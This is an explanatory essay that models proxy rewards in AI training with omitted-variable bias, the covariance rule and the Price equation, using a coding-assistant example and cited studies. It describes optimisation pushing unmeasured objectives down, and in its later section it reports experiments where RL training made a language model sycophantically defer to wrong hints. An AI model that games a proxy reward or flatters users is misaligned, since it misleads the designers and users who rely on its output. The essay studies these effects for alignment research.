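# Omitted-variable bias as a model of proxy rewards: which way does optimisation push an unmeasured objective?

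## What do omitted-variable bias and proxy rewards have in common?

Omitted-variable bias is the error that arises when a regression leaves out a variable that both influences the outcome and correlates with an included variable. The coefficient on the included variable then includes part of the missing variable's effect. In the usual classroom example, people with more schooling may also have more ability, so a regression of earnings on schooling alone can overstate how much an extra year of schooling raises earnings.

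A proxy reward is a score used in training an AI system as a stand-in for what its designer wants. For example, the designer of a coding assistant may want code that works and that other programmers can still understand and change years later. A computer can count passed tests in seconds, but scoring maintainability automatically is much harder, so the designer rewards only passed tests. The reward then omits maintainability, just as the earnings regression omitted ability.

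Econometrics has a formula for the sign and size of the error in the first case. Could the same formula predict whether maintainability rises, stays the same or falls in the second case, once training increases the number of passed tests? Parts of an answer come from econometrics, evolutionary biology, the economics of incentives and AI alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend). Combining them is a construction, not an established result, and it fails in places. The two cases also differ because leaving maintainability out of a reward may change the code that the assistant writes, while leaving ability out of a regression makes the economist's estimate wrong without changing anyone's ability.

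### Covariance, correlation and slope

Suppose the assistant has written eight patches (changes to an existing program), and reviewers have scored each one for tests passed (M) and maintainability (V). Every score is +1 or −1, meaning one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above or below the average. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so M and V both have a variance of 1.

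| | V = +1 | V = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| M = +1 | 3 patches | 1 patch |
| M = −1 | 1 patch | 3 patches |

The covariance of M and V is the average product of their deviations from their own averages. This product is +1 for the six patches whose deviations have matching signs and −1 for the other two, so the covariance is (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5. Its positive sign means that patches that pass more tests tend to be easier to maintain. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1 and is also 0.5 here.

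A regression slope is the tilt of the straight line that best predicts one quantity from another, where "best" means the smallest total of squared errors. For predicting V from M, the slope is

δ = Cov(M, V) / Var(M) = 0.5.

The table shows this too, since V averages +0.5 among the patches with M = +1 and −0.5 among those with M = −1, a rise of 1 over a gap of 2. This δ, the auxiliary slope, always has the same sign as the covariance and the correlation, but its size depends on the units. If maintainability scores varied twice as widely, δ would double and the correlation would stay at 0.5.

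### The bias formula

Let the designer's true objective be a weighted sum,

U = M + γV,

where γ is the weight on the omitted objective. Suppose the designer has test counts and an overall verdict on each patch, perhaps from senior engineers, but no separate score for maintainability. The natural move is to regress the verdict U on M alone.

To find the slope, write V as its own regression line plus whatever the line misses: V = a + δM + e. Here a is a constant, and least squares guarantees that the leftover e has zero correlation with M. Substituting into U gives

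U = M + γ(a + δM + e) = γa + (1 + γδ)M + γe.

The remaining term, γe, is uncorrelated with M, so regressing U on M alone gives a slope of 1 + γδ. If the regression also included V, the slope on M would be 1, which is M's weight in U. The difference between the two slopes, γδ, is the omitted-variable bias.

In the eight-patch example with γ = 1, the four patches with M = +1 have U scores of 2, 2, 2 and 0, which average 1.5. The other four average −1.5. Average U therefore rises by 3 when M rises by 2, and the slope of 1.5 matches 1 + γδ, since γδ is 0.5.

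Econometricians call the regression with the missing variable "short" and the one that includes it "long". Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021) use these terms in *Long Story Short* and extend the bias formula from linear models to a broad class of nonlinear ones. The linear version has an older name, Cochran's formula. Ding (2024) proves it in *Linear Model and Extensions* for any number of included and omitted variables, and stresses that it is pure linear algebra, so it holds for any table of numbers, whether or not a statistical model behind them is true. γδ therefore describes only the patches that already exist, not the ninth patch or the patches that the assistant will write after a month of training.

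According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), the direction of the bias is the sign of the omitted variable's coefficient times the sign of the auxiliary slope. In the notation used for the coding assistant, these are the signs of γ and δ. The last column is made up for illustration.

| Sign of γ | Sign of δ | Bias γδ | Slope of U on M alone | A possible V for the coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
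| + | + | + | above 1 | Maintainability, if patches that pass more tests are also tidier |
| + | − | − | below 1 | Running speed, if patches that pass more tests run slower |
| − | + | − | below 1 | Length, which the designer dislikes, if patches that pass more tests are longer |
| − | − | + | above 1 | Copied code, which the designer dislikes, if patches that pass more tests contain less of it |

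The sign of γ is mostly a matter of how V is defined. A designer who dislikes length can define V as brevity, which flips the signs of both γ and δ and leaves their product unchanged. The size of the product matters more. When γδ falls below −1, the short slope turns negative, and patches that pass more tests are on average worse by the designer's own standards. With δ = −0.5, this happens when γ exceeds 2.

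A δ of zero removes the bias, but it doesn't show that the omitted and included variables are unrelated. Chernozhukov and colleagues give an example in which the included variable is the square of the omitted one, and the omitted one follows a bell curve centred on zero. The omitted variable completely determines the included one, yet their covariance is zero and the bias vanishes. The same would happen with the assistant if M = V². If a designer kept only the patches with high M, average maintainability would not change, but the remaining patches would be a mixture of very tidy and very messy ones.

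### Policies, rewards and proxies

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every available action in each situation. For the coding assistant, the situation is the request and the code so far, and an action is the next piece of text. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which the policy acts, receives rewards, and shifts towards actions that earned higher rewards.

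Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) formalise this in *Correlated Proxies*. They define a policy's return as its average reward over the situations it reaches and the actions it takes there, with later rewards counting for less. Training changes that average by changing how often each situation and action occurs. They call the starting behaviour the base policy. In the running example, the base policy is the assistant before reinforcement learning, and the eight patches are a very small sample from it. The drift of the omitted objective is the change in average V from the base policy to the trained one.

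Designers usually leave things out of a reward for a reason. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose reward would have to cover arrival time, passenger comfort, compliance with traffic laws and much else. Many of these are hard to measure or to weigh against one another. They say designers instead picture ordinary behaviour and pick a score that tracks the goal there. In one of their test environments, a traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars help to regulate the flow of human drivers. The true goal is a low total commute time, and average speed is a sensible stand-in because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive as they usually do. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define a proxy reward as one that correlates positively with the true reward under the base policy.

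That definition does not determine the sign of δ, which relates M to V rather than to U. By the bias formula, the covariance of M with U is positive exactly when 1 + γδ is positive. So tests passed can qualify as a proxy for overall quality even if δ is negative, provided that γδ stays above −1.

Proxies can also go wrong in ways other than omission. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, calls a proxy a "subset proxy" if it covers only some of the features that matter, so M is a subset proxy for M + γV. Neth contrasts this with a correlated proxy, which scores something the designer does not care about at all and is useful only because that thing tends to accompany something the designer does care about. Laidlaw and colleagues use "correlated proxy" in a broader sense. A proxy can also contain all the right features with the wrong weights. Pan and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Reward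 Misspecification*, call this misweighting, and leaving V out amounts to misweighting it with a weight of zero. Test counts in real software are partly correlated proxies, since a passed test is only evidence that the code works. Treating M as valuable in its own right keeps the arithmetic simple but ignores the case where the tests pass and the program still fails.

### One slope, two readings

The designer now has a short slope of 1.5 and wants to know what effect passing more tests will have. That depends on how the assistant comes to pass them.

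One way is selection, which raises M by making existing high-M behaviour more frequent. Suppose the designer discards the four patches with M = −1. Average M rises from 0 to 1. Average V rises from 0 to 0.5, because three of the four remaining patches are easy to maintain, and average U rises from 0 to 1.5. No patch has changed, but average maintainability rose because the patches that pass the tests were already more likely to be easy to maintain. δ is the rise in average V per unit rise in average M.

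The other way to raise M is intervention, which changes what produces it. Suppose the designer keeps all eight patches and the assistant learns to repair the specific failures the tests expose, without changing how readable the code is. Average M again rises by 1, but average V stays at 0, even though the two were correlated in the original patches. U therefore rises by 1 instead of 1.5. The 0.5 difference is γδ, which under this reading is the designer's forecast error per unit of M.

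The word "bias" fits only the second reading. An economist who studies schooling usually wants to know how much another year would change a person's earnings with ability held fixed, so the long slope is the target and the short slope is off by γδ. A designer who only selects has no reason to hold V fixed, because V will move. The right forecast for that designer is the short slope, 1 + γδ, rather than the long slope of 1.

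Ding also notes that Cochran's formula resembles the chain rule of calculus. If V were a function of M with slope δ, raising M by one unit would add 1 to U directly and γδ through V. But Ding adds that regression lines do not establish such a deterministic relationship. If passing tests did cause code to become maintainable at that rate, even an intervention on M would change V as forecast. The covariance is the same whether or not the relationship is causal, so the designer cannot use it to tell which is true.

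We can calculate the gap in a larger example where training raises M by 2, still with γ = 1, unit variances and a correlation of 0.5. Selecting among the eight patches cannot raise M that much, because none of them scores above 1. The example therefore uses a larger pool with finer scores, in which some patches lie two or more standard deviations above the average and the same straight line links V to M throughout. The forecast gain in U is 2 × 1.5 = 3.

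| How M rises by 2 | Change in V | Change in U | Shortfall from the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of existing high-M patches | +1 | 3 | 0 |
| Intervention that leaves V untouched | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Intervention in which each unit of M costs 0.3 of V | −0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The last row covers cases in which the two objectives compete, for instance because time spent on passing tests leaves less for tidying up. This row is the most likely to mislead a designer. U has risen by 1.4, so a designer who looks only at overall quality will see a success, though a smaller one than promised, while maintainability has fallen by more than half a standard deviation. With γ = 1, U would not fall until each unit of M reduced V by more than one unit.

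The forecast can also be too low. If the correlation is −0.5 instead, the forecast gain drops to 2 × 0.5 = 1. An intervention that leaves V unchanged still produces a gain of 2, because the loss in V that the designer expected doesn't occur.

Training can also mix the routes. If half of the rise in M comes from selection and half from the costly intervention, V gains 0.5 from the first half and loses 0.3 from the second, for a net rise of 0.2. At these rates, V falls overall if selection supplies less than 37.5 per cent of the rise. The drift can therefore change sign while the correlation the designer measured on the base policy stays the same.

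*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, raises the same difficulty for surrogate metrics in general. Researchers often judge whether a metric is trustworthy by checking that it correlates with the target, but a correlation doesn't show that improving the metric will keep improving the target as optimisation pressure grows. The popular form of this worry is Goodhart's law, that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The three outcomes in the table show that the law is too blunt as a prediction, because in the first row M became a target and remained a good measure.

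### Omitted-payoff bias

The nearest precedent in economics is a study of bail, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). It examines whether a machine-learning algorithm could improve on judges' decisions about whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. These decisions depend on predicting what the defendant would do if released, and such algorithms are good at prediction. But judges may also care about things other than the outcome the algorithm predicts, such as violent crime in particular or racial inequities.

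In *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) describe a problem that arises when an algorithm's builders assume that the predicted outcome is all that matters, and so leave out other things the decision-maker cares about. They call this omitted payoff bias and credit the 2018 study. How serious it is depends on the decision. Pre-trial release is supposed to depend on a narrow set of risks, chiefly flight and public safety, so a risk score covers most of what counts. Sentencing also involves the defendant's circumstances, culpability and remorse, and society's sense of just deserts, so the same kind of score covers much less of what counts.

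Omitted-payoff bias comes from a term missing from the objective, as in the bail case, whereas ordinary omitted-variable bias comes from a variable missing from the explanation of an outcome, which makes a coefficient wrong. The bail algorithm could predict perfectly and still make poor recommendations. More data about defendants would not help, because the fault lies in what the designer chose as its prediction target.

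The bail study also has a problem of the ordinary kind. Researchers observe crimes only for defendants whom judges released, and judges may have released them because of something missing from the data set. Ludwig and Mullainathan call this the selective labels problem, and econometric tools can address it. Since some judges are stricter than others and cases reach them more or less at random, Kleinberg and colleagues could compare the algorithm's choices with those of stricter judges, but such a comparison cannot reveal an objective that nobody wrote down.

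Ludwig and Mullainathan warn against declaring an algorithm better than a judge because it wins on one dimension. They report that the 2018 study trained its algorithm to predict failure to appear in court, the outcome on which New York law focuses, and then checked how its decisions would affect the omitted payoffs, namely re-arrests, violence and racial disparities. In one policy simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7 per cent with no change in the jailing rate, or jailing fell by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities.

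In the terms of the coding example, M rose and the unmeasured objectives improved with it. The simulation was also close to pure selection, because it re-sorted an existing pool of defendants into those who go home and those who stay in jail, and gave none of them a reason to change their behaviour to get a better score. A correlation has the best chance of predicting the drift in that setting. The definition of omitted-payoff bias identifies only what is missing, not the direction of the drift. The auxiliary slope adds a sign and a size, as long as the optimiser keeps choosing among things that already exist.

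## Which way does mild optimisation push the unmeasured objective?

Discarding every patch with M = −1 is a crude form of selection. Reinforcement learning usually makes patches that pass more tests somewhat more likely and the others somewhat less likely. A simple model of this multiplies each patch's probability by exp(tM), where t is the strength of optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

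At t = 0 nothing changes. At t = 0.5, the probability of each of the four patches with M = +1 rises from 12.5 per cent to 18.3 per cent, and the probability of each of the other four falls to 6.7 per cent. Average M rises from 0 to 0.46 and average V from 0 to 0.23. V has again gained half as much as M, so the ratio is still δ.

### The covariance rule

To see where the ratio comes from, write π₀(y) for the probability of patch y under the base policy. The reweighted policy is

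π_t(y) = π₀(y) exp(tM(y)) / Z(t),

where Z(t) is the base-policy average of exp(tM), which does the rescaling. With E₀ for averages under the base policy and E_t for averages under the reweighted one, average maintainability is

E_t[V] = E₀[V exp(tM)] / Z(t).

Now increase t slightly. The derivative of exp(tM) is M exp(tM), so the quotient rule gives

d/dt E_t[V] = E_t[MV] − E_t[M] E_t[V] = Cov_t(M, V).

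So average V changes at a rate equal to its covariance with M under the current policy, which is the covariance rule. The same derivation works for any quantity in place of V. Applied to M itself, it shows that average M rises at the rate Var_t(M). The rate for V divided by the rate for M is therefore Cov_t(M, V) / Var_t(M), which at t = 0 equals δ, the auxiliary slope from the bias formula. The true objective U = M + γV starts to change at the rate Var(M)(1 + γδ), which is the short slope times the variance of M.

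The variance of M is never negative, so average M cannot fall under this kind of reweighting. But average V starts to fall as soon as training begins if V's covariance with M is negative.

The covariance is taken under the current policy, so it changes as the policy moves. In the eight-patch example, it falls from 0.5 to 0.39 by t = 0.5 because most of the probability is now on patches with the same M. Multiplying the starting covariance by t would predict a rise in V of 0.25, slightly more than the actual 0.23. The covariance only shrinks in this example, but in other cases it can change sign.

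Many omitted objectives are binary, such as whether a patch contains a copied block of code. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the covariance rule for one such behaviour, a language model's agreement with a user's false belief. If a share p of the base policy's answers shows the behaviour, its covariance with M is p(1 − p) times the gap in average M between answers that show it and answers that don't. If patches with copied code score 0.4 higher on average, then at t = 0.5 copying becomes more common by about 5 percentage points when half of the base policy's patches contain it, but by only about 1.8 points when a tenth do, and not at all when none do, because reweighting cannot introduce it.

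### KL divergence

The value of t depends on the units of M, so it is a poor way to compare one training run with another. The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Take the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, then average these logarithms over answers drawn from the new policy:

KL = E_t[log(π_t / π₀)].

The KL divergence is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and it grows as the new policy concentrates on things the base policy seldom did. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. In a post on Goodhart's law from the GPT-3 era, OpenAI uses KL to measure the amount of optimisation and gives a special case. If the new policy draws from the base policy until it gets an answer in some chosen subset, the KL is minus the logarithm of that subset's probability under the base policy. Discarding half of the patches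 therefore gives a KL of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and keeping only the best 1 per cent gives 4.6. The gentler reweighting at t = 0.5 gives 0.11.

KL is also the reason for using exp(tM). Developers often subtract a penalty proportional to KL from the reward, to keep the trained model near the base model. When the reward is M, the policy that maximises average M minus KL/t is exactly the exponential reweighting, as Shapira and colleagues set out. No other policy with the same KL can have a higher average M, because it would then score above the maximum of that objective. Training algorithms only approximate this optimum, partly because a neural network cannot adjust each answer's probability separately.

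### When M and V follow bell curves

The rule holds at every strength when M and V are jointly Gaussian, meaning that each follows a bell curve and so does any weighted sum of them. The density of M is proportional to exp(−(M − μ)²/2σ_M²), where μ is the average of M and σ_M is its standard deviation. Multiplying by exp(tM) and completing the square gives a bell curve of the same width centred on μ + tσ_M², so the average of M rises by tσ_M².

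V can again be written as a + δM + e. If the scores are jointly Gaussian, the residual e is independent of M. Reweighting by M therefore does not change the distribution of e, and the mean of V shifts by δ times the shift in the mean of M, while the covariance stays the same.

The KL between two bell curves of equal width is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the variance, which here comes to t²σ_M²/2. Solving for t, and using δσ_M = ρσ_V, where ρ is the correlation and σ_V the standard deviation of V, gives

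gain in M = σ_M √(2KL)

change in V = ρσ_V √(2KL).

| KL (nats) | Gain in M (standard deviations) | Change in V if ρ = 0.5 | Change in V if ρ = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | +1 | −0.2 |
| 8 | 4 | +2 | −0.4 |

Because the gain grows with the square root of the KL, doubling the gain takes four times the KL. A designer who could score maintainability and optimise it directly would raise V by σ_V√(2KL). Optimising test counts instead raises V by ρ times that amount, so with a correlation of 0.5 the designer gets half the gain in maintainability for the same KL.

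The ratio between the two gains is fixed whenever the average of V at each level of M lies on a straight line, even if the scores are not Gaussian. Any reweighting that depends on M alone then moves V by δ for each unit of M. For example, three methods that each use about 2 nats on Gaussian scores with ρ = 0.5 raise M by different amounts, but V always rises by half as much as M. Exponential reweighting raises M by 2 standard deviations and V by 1.00. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score, raises M by 1.84 and V by 0.92 when n = 19. Keeping the top 13.5 per cent of answers raises M by 1.61 and V by 0.80.

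When the line is not straight, the selection method matters. For best-of-n, Shapira and colleagues show that the drift is n times the covariance of V with qⁿ⁻¹, where q is the share of base answers that score no higher than the given answer. With n = 2, this is twice the covariance between V and the rank of M. A single patch with an enormous score can dominate Cov(M, V) but has little effect on a covariance with ranks, so the two methods can push V in opposite directions, even from the same base policy.

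The formula for M is exact only for a bell curve, but it also gives an upper bound for some other distributions. The bound depends on the reward's tails, meaning how often the base policy produces extreme scores. If the tails are no heavier than a bell curve's, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the gain by √(2σ²KL), where σ describes the width of the tails. For somewhat heavier tails, its bound has an extra term proportional to KL. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) uses the same square-root bound.

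These ceilings apply to any quantity with those tails, so they also limit how far V can move up or down, but they don't determine which way it moves.

Real training can go far along the curve. In the settings that OpenAI describes, such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need n to be around 60,000 to reach that. On the Gaussian formula, 10 nats would put average M about 4.5 standard deviations above its starting point. The base policy almost never produces answers with M that high, so a sample of its answers is weak evidence that the relationship between M and V stays linear there.

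### The Price equation

Evolutionary biologists have long had a more general version of the covariance rule. In *Selection and Covariance*, Price (1970) gave a formula for how a gene's frequency changes from one generation to the next. Under selection alone, the change equals the covariance between how many offspring each parent has and how common the gene is in that parent, divided by the average number of offspring.

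The modern form applies to any trait. With V as the trait,

change in average V = Cov(w, V) + E[wΔV].

Here w is a parent's relative fitness, its share of the offspring generation divided by its share of the parent generation, and ΔV is the difference in V between offspring and parent. The equation follows from subtracting the old average of V, E[V], from the new one, E[w(V + ΔV)]. Since w averages 1, E[wV] − E[V] is the covariance of w and V, and the remaining term is E[wΔV]. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the covariance the selection term and E[wΔV] the transmission term.

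Price's equation does not require genes. Price gave the example of students whose chance of passing a course depends on their IQ. If IQs stay the same during the course, the covariance term alone gives the difference in average IQ between those who enter and those who finish. If the course changes their IQs, the difference also includes the transmission term.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for reinforcement learning. The "parents" are the current policy's answers, and w is an answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before the step. When the designer discards four of the eight patches, w is 2 for the patches that remain and 0 for the others, and Cov(w, V) is 0.5, as before. If a formatting tool then lowers the maintainability of every remaining patch by 0.2, the transmission term is −0.2 and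 the net change is 0.3.

Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity and makes no prediction, and Soubki and colleagues call it an accounting mechanism. A designer can't calculate w before training, because it depends on the trained policy. The covariance rule therefore assumes a form for w. If w is exp(tM)/Z(t), then for small t it is close to 1 + t(M − E[M]), and Cov(w, V) is close to t Cov(M, V). The designer can estimate Cov(M, V) before training if somebody scores V on a sample of the base policy's answers.

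The rule assumes that behaviours are fixed. A given patch must be equally maintainable before and after training, and the base policy must already have some chance of writing every patch that the trained policy writes. Soubki and colleagues point out that the transmission term is zero for any trait that depends only on the prompt and the answer, because the same text has the same trait whichever version of the model wrote it. The rule also requires small steps, unless the average of V is a linear function of M.

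The most demanding assumption is that training only selects, so that w depends on M and on nothing else related to V. The assistant that learns to repair failing patches without making them any tidier breaks this assumption. After training, all its patches have M = +1, and half of them are tidy. Tidy patches with M = +1 have grown from 37.5 per cent of patches in the base policy to 50 per cent, so their w is 4/3. Untidy patches with M = +1 have grown from 12.5 to 50 per cent, so their w is 4. So w depends on tidiness as well as on M. Cov(w, V) is zero, and the Price equation correctly gives no change in V, whereas the covariance rule would have forecast a rise.

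### Traits that come along with selection

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, selecting them only for tameness. Soubki and colleagues recount that within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears, curled tails and shorter, wider snouts. Tameness was the measured reward, and ear floppiness was one of many unmeasured traits. The covariance rule would explain the ears if tamer foxes also tended to carry genes for floppier ears. The outcome fits that explanation, but testing it would require knowing how tameness and those genes covaried among the early foxes.

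Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, gave biologists a way to handle many such traits at once, by regressing relative fitness on several traits together (Svensson, 2023, *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*). Each trait's coefficient, its selection gradient, measures direct selection on that trait with the others held fixed. A trait's selection differential is the total shift that selection produces in it within a generation. *Selection on multiple characters*, a set of teaching notes, gives this differential as a sum over all the traits, where each term is one trait's gradient times its covariance with the trait whose differential is being calculated.

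Suppose tameness has a gradient of b, and floppy ears have a gradient of zero because the breeder ignores them. The differential for ears is then b times the covariance of tameness and ears, which is the covariance rule with b in place of t.

It is also omitted-variable bias. A biologist who regressed breeding success on ear shape alone would find a positive slope, and adding tameness would reduce that slope to zero. As with the patches, the short slope is useful for forecasting but misleading about direct selection. Svensson's history of the method is largely about this distinction. In 1987 Thomas Mitchell-Olds and Ruth Shaw warned that even a statistically significant gradient doesn't prove that selection targets the trait, especially when the regression omits correlated traits.

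Selection changes the next generation of foxes only if they pass their traits on. If well-fed cubs grow up both tamer and larger, choosing tame parents also selects large ones, but their own cubs need not be larger. Biologists therefore predict the response to selection from genetic covariances, using the equation Δz = Gβ, where Δz lists the changes in trait averages, G is the table of genetic variances and covariances, and β lists the selection gradients. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) note that this equation covers only measured traits. Directly estimating the genetic covariance between a trait and fitness avoids that limit, but cannot separate direct selection from indirect selection.

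A designer wrote the reward and so knows every part of it, whereas a biologist has no written specification of what makes a wild animal reproduce.

### Rewards with several parts

Most practical rewards combine several scores. Suppose the designer now pays the coding assistant for tests passed (M₁) and running speed (M₂), with weights a₁ and a₂, so that M = a₁M₁ + a₂M₂. Covariances add, so the rate at which maintainability changes is

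Cov(M, V) = a₁ Cov(M₁, V) + a₂ Cov(M₂, V).

Suppose both weights are 1 and maintainability has a covariance of 0.3 with tests passed and −0.5 with speed, perhaps because the fastest patches rely on obscure tricks. The covariances sum to −0.2, so maintainability falls even though patches that pass more tests tend to be easier to maintain. A designer who checked only the correlation with tests passed would expect maintainability to rise.

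Assume also that all three scores are Gaussian with a variance of 1, and that tests passed and speed are uncorrelated. After 0.5 nats of optimisation, tests passed and speed have each risen by 0.71 standard deviations, and maintainability has fallen by 0.14. Doubling the weight on tests would make maintainability rise instead, because 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 is positive. Maintainability stays the same when the weight on tests is 5/3 of the weight on speed. These weights apply to standardised scores, though. If the designer adds raw scores together, the one that varies most has the most influence, whatever the nominal weights are.

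Optimisation can lower even a quantity that the designer rewards. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* splits each trait's response into a direct part, from the trait's own variance, and an indirect part, from its covariances with the other traits. The same split works for rewards. If the reward gives tests a weight of 1 and speed a weight of 2, and the covariance between them is −0.6, the direct part for tests is 1 and the indirect part is −1.2. The assistant therefore starts to pass fewer tests, although every passed test still adds to its reward.

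Designers also revise rewards partway through training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, apply the covariance rule to these revisions and test their forecasts in training runs. To a first approximation, the effect of an edit on any behaviour is proportional to that behaviour's covariance with the change in the reward. They compute the covariance among answers to the same prompt and average over prompts, because training reweights the answers to each prompt separately. A designer who adds a speed bonus to an existing reward for tests therefore needs the covariance of maintainability with the bonus to forecast the effect on maintainability, measured on patches from the assistant at that point in training.

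## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning follow this rule?

The derivation of the covariance rule gives every patch its own probability, which training can raise without side effects on unrelated patches. But a language model uses one set of parameters to produce every answer to every prompt, so an update that makes one answer more likely changes the probabilities of many others. In experiments from 2026, the covariance measured before training usually predicted the direction in which behaviour changed within the training tasks, but it predicted the size of the change poorly. For behaviour outside those tasks, there was often no such covariance to measure.

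### Group relative policy optimisation

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often eight, and a grader scores each one. GRPO then calculates each answer's advantage,

A = (M − group average of M) / (group standard deviation of M),

and changes the model's parameters so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

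Suppose the coding assistant writes eight patches for one request, and each patch scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If four pass, each passing patch gets an advantage of +1 and each failing patch gets −1. If seven pass, each passing patch gets +0.38 and the failing one gets −2.65. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the assistant learns nothing from the request.

If an update only raised the log-probability of each answer to a request in proportion to its advantage, average maintainability on that request would start to change in proportion to Cov(M, V) divided by the standard deviation of M. This division can't change the sign for a single request, but it can change the sign of the total across requests, because it makes GRPO give extra weight to requests where the scores vary little. For example, if one request has a 50 per cent pass rate and a covariance of +0.04, and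 another has an 87.5 per cent pass rate and a covariance of −0.03, the covariances sum to +0.01. After dividing by standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.33, they become +0.08 and −0.09, which sum to −0.01.

The covariance rule also assumes that training mostly selects among behaviours the model already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning for reasoning works partly this way. The models in its experiments shifted towards strategies already in their pretraining data, and this shift sometimes raised scores more than getting better at a strategy did. Training could also lead a model to use different strategies on different problems, so an omitted objective might rise on one kind of problem and fall on another.

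### A simulation with independent probabilities

Soubki and colleagues began with a case in which the rule's assumptions nearly hold. Their simulated policy has 16 possible actions for each of 512 prompts, and a separate adjustable number sets each action's probability. Every action has a hidden quality drawn from a bell curve, and higher quality makes a reward more likely. Some actions also have a trait that never affects the reward, but the researchers could make it more or less common among high-quality actions.

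Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait spread when it was more common among good actions and declined when it was more common among bad ones. When no action had the trait at the start, its frequency stayed at zero. The reward was the same in every run, so only the trait's starting frequency and its correlation with good actions could explain the differences.

### Hints from the user

In the next experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. In a typical question, the model had to choose the value of (36 + 22) × 6 from four options, after reading that another person had suggested option D. It earned a reward of 1 for the correct option and 0 otherwise, whether or not it agreed with the suggestion. The researchers varied how often the suggestion was correct, from 10 to 90 per cent, and ran 100 updates with 16 new questions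 each. The omitted objective is independence from the suggestion, and deferring to the suggestion is a form of sycophancy.

The covariance between agreeing with the hint and being correct changes sign when hints are correct 25 per cent of the time. To see why, let h be the probability that the hint is correct, and suppose the model guesses at random. When its answer matches the hint, it is correct with probability h. When its answer doesn't match, the correct option is among the other three with probability 1 − h, so the answer is correct with probability (1 − h)/3. The gap is

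h − (1 − h)/3 = (4h − 1)/3.

The model matches the hint a quarter of the time, so the covariance is this gap times ¼ × ¾, or (4h − 1)/16. It is negative when h is below 25 per cent and positive when h is above it.

| Hint correct | Covariance for a model that guesses | Influence of wrong hints after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.0375 | near zero |
| 25% | 0 | near zero |
| 50% | +0.0625 | almost total |
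| 75% | +0.125 | almost total |
| 90% | +0.1625 | almost total |

A model that can do some arithmetic has the same threshold. If it answers correctly with probability s regardless of the hint, and spreads its mistakes evenly, the covariance among answers to the same prompt averages s(1 − s)(4h − 1)/3, where h is the probability that the hint is correct. This average is zero at h = 1/4 and positive above it, because with four options a hint is evidence for the answer it gives only if it is correct more than a quarter of the time.

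The threshold changes once the model starts copying. If the model copies the hint half the time and otherwise solves the problem with 50 per cent accuracy, the covariance is positive only when hints are correct more than about 44 per cent of the time. For a model that copies nearly always, the threshold approaches its accuracy without hints, because copying more increases reward only if hints are correct more often than the model's own arithmetic.

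The measured results fit these signs, with two reservations. First, no run used a hint accuracy between 25 and 50 per cent, so the experiment doesn't locate the threshold within that range. Second, at 10 per cent the covariance is negative, so the model should have learned to avoid the suggested option, but its sycophancy score stayed near zero. The researchers' measure of sycophancy compares how often the model picks a given wrong option when the hint suggests it and when the hint suggests another wrong option. A model that always avoided the suggested option and otherwise guessed would score −1/3. One possible reason for the result is that avoidance raises a guesser's accuracy only from 25 to 30 per cent, whereas copying a hint that is correct half the time raises it to 50 per cent.

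The experiment also shows that the predicted direction depends on which prompts a designer uses to measure the covariance. All the test questions had wrong hints. Agreeing with a wrong hint never earns a reward, so a designer who measured the covariance on those questions would find it negative and expect sycophancy to fall. Instead, sycophancy rose almost to the maximum when training hints were correct at least half the time. A policy with separate probabilities for each prompt could have learned to agree with correct hints and reject wrong ones. The small language model apparently could not tell them apart well enough, so what it learned from correct hints carried over to wrong ones.

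### Features inside the model

Soubki and colleagues also tracked traits that are not visible in the text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Before training, they correlated the features with correct answers and chose 15 to follow: the five with the strongest positive correlations (around 0.26), the five with the strongest negative correlations (between −0.37 and −0.40), and five controls with correlations close to zero.

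At first they trained only the layers above the one where they measured the features. Training could therefore change how often the model gave a particular answer, but not that answer's feature scores. Over 20 updates, features with positive starting correlations generally rose and those with negative ones generally fell.

But the features levelled off after three to five updates, while the share of correct answers in training kept improving, from 16 per cent in the first three batches to 63 per cent in the last three. If the features had changed by a fixed amount per unit of reward, they would have kept rising or falling too. The starting correlation gave the direction of the early changes but would have badly overstated the later ones.

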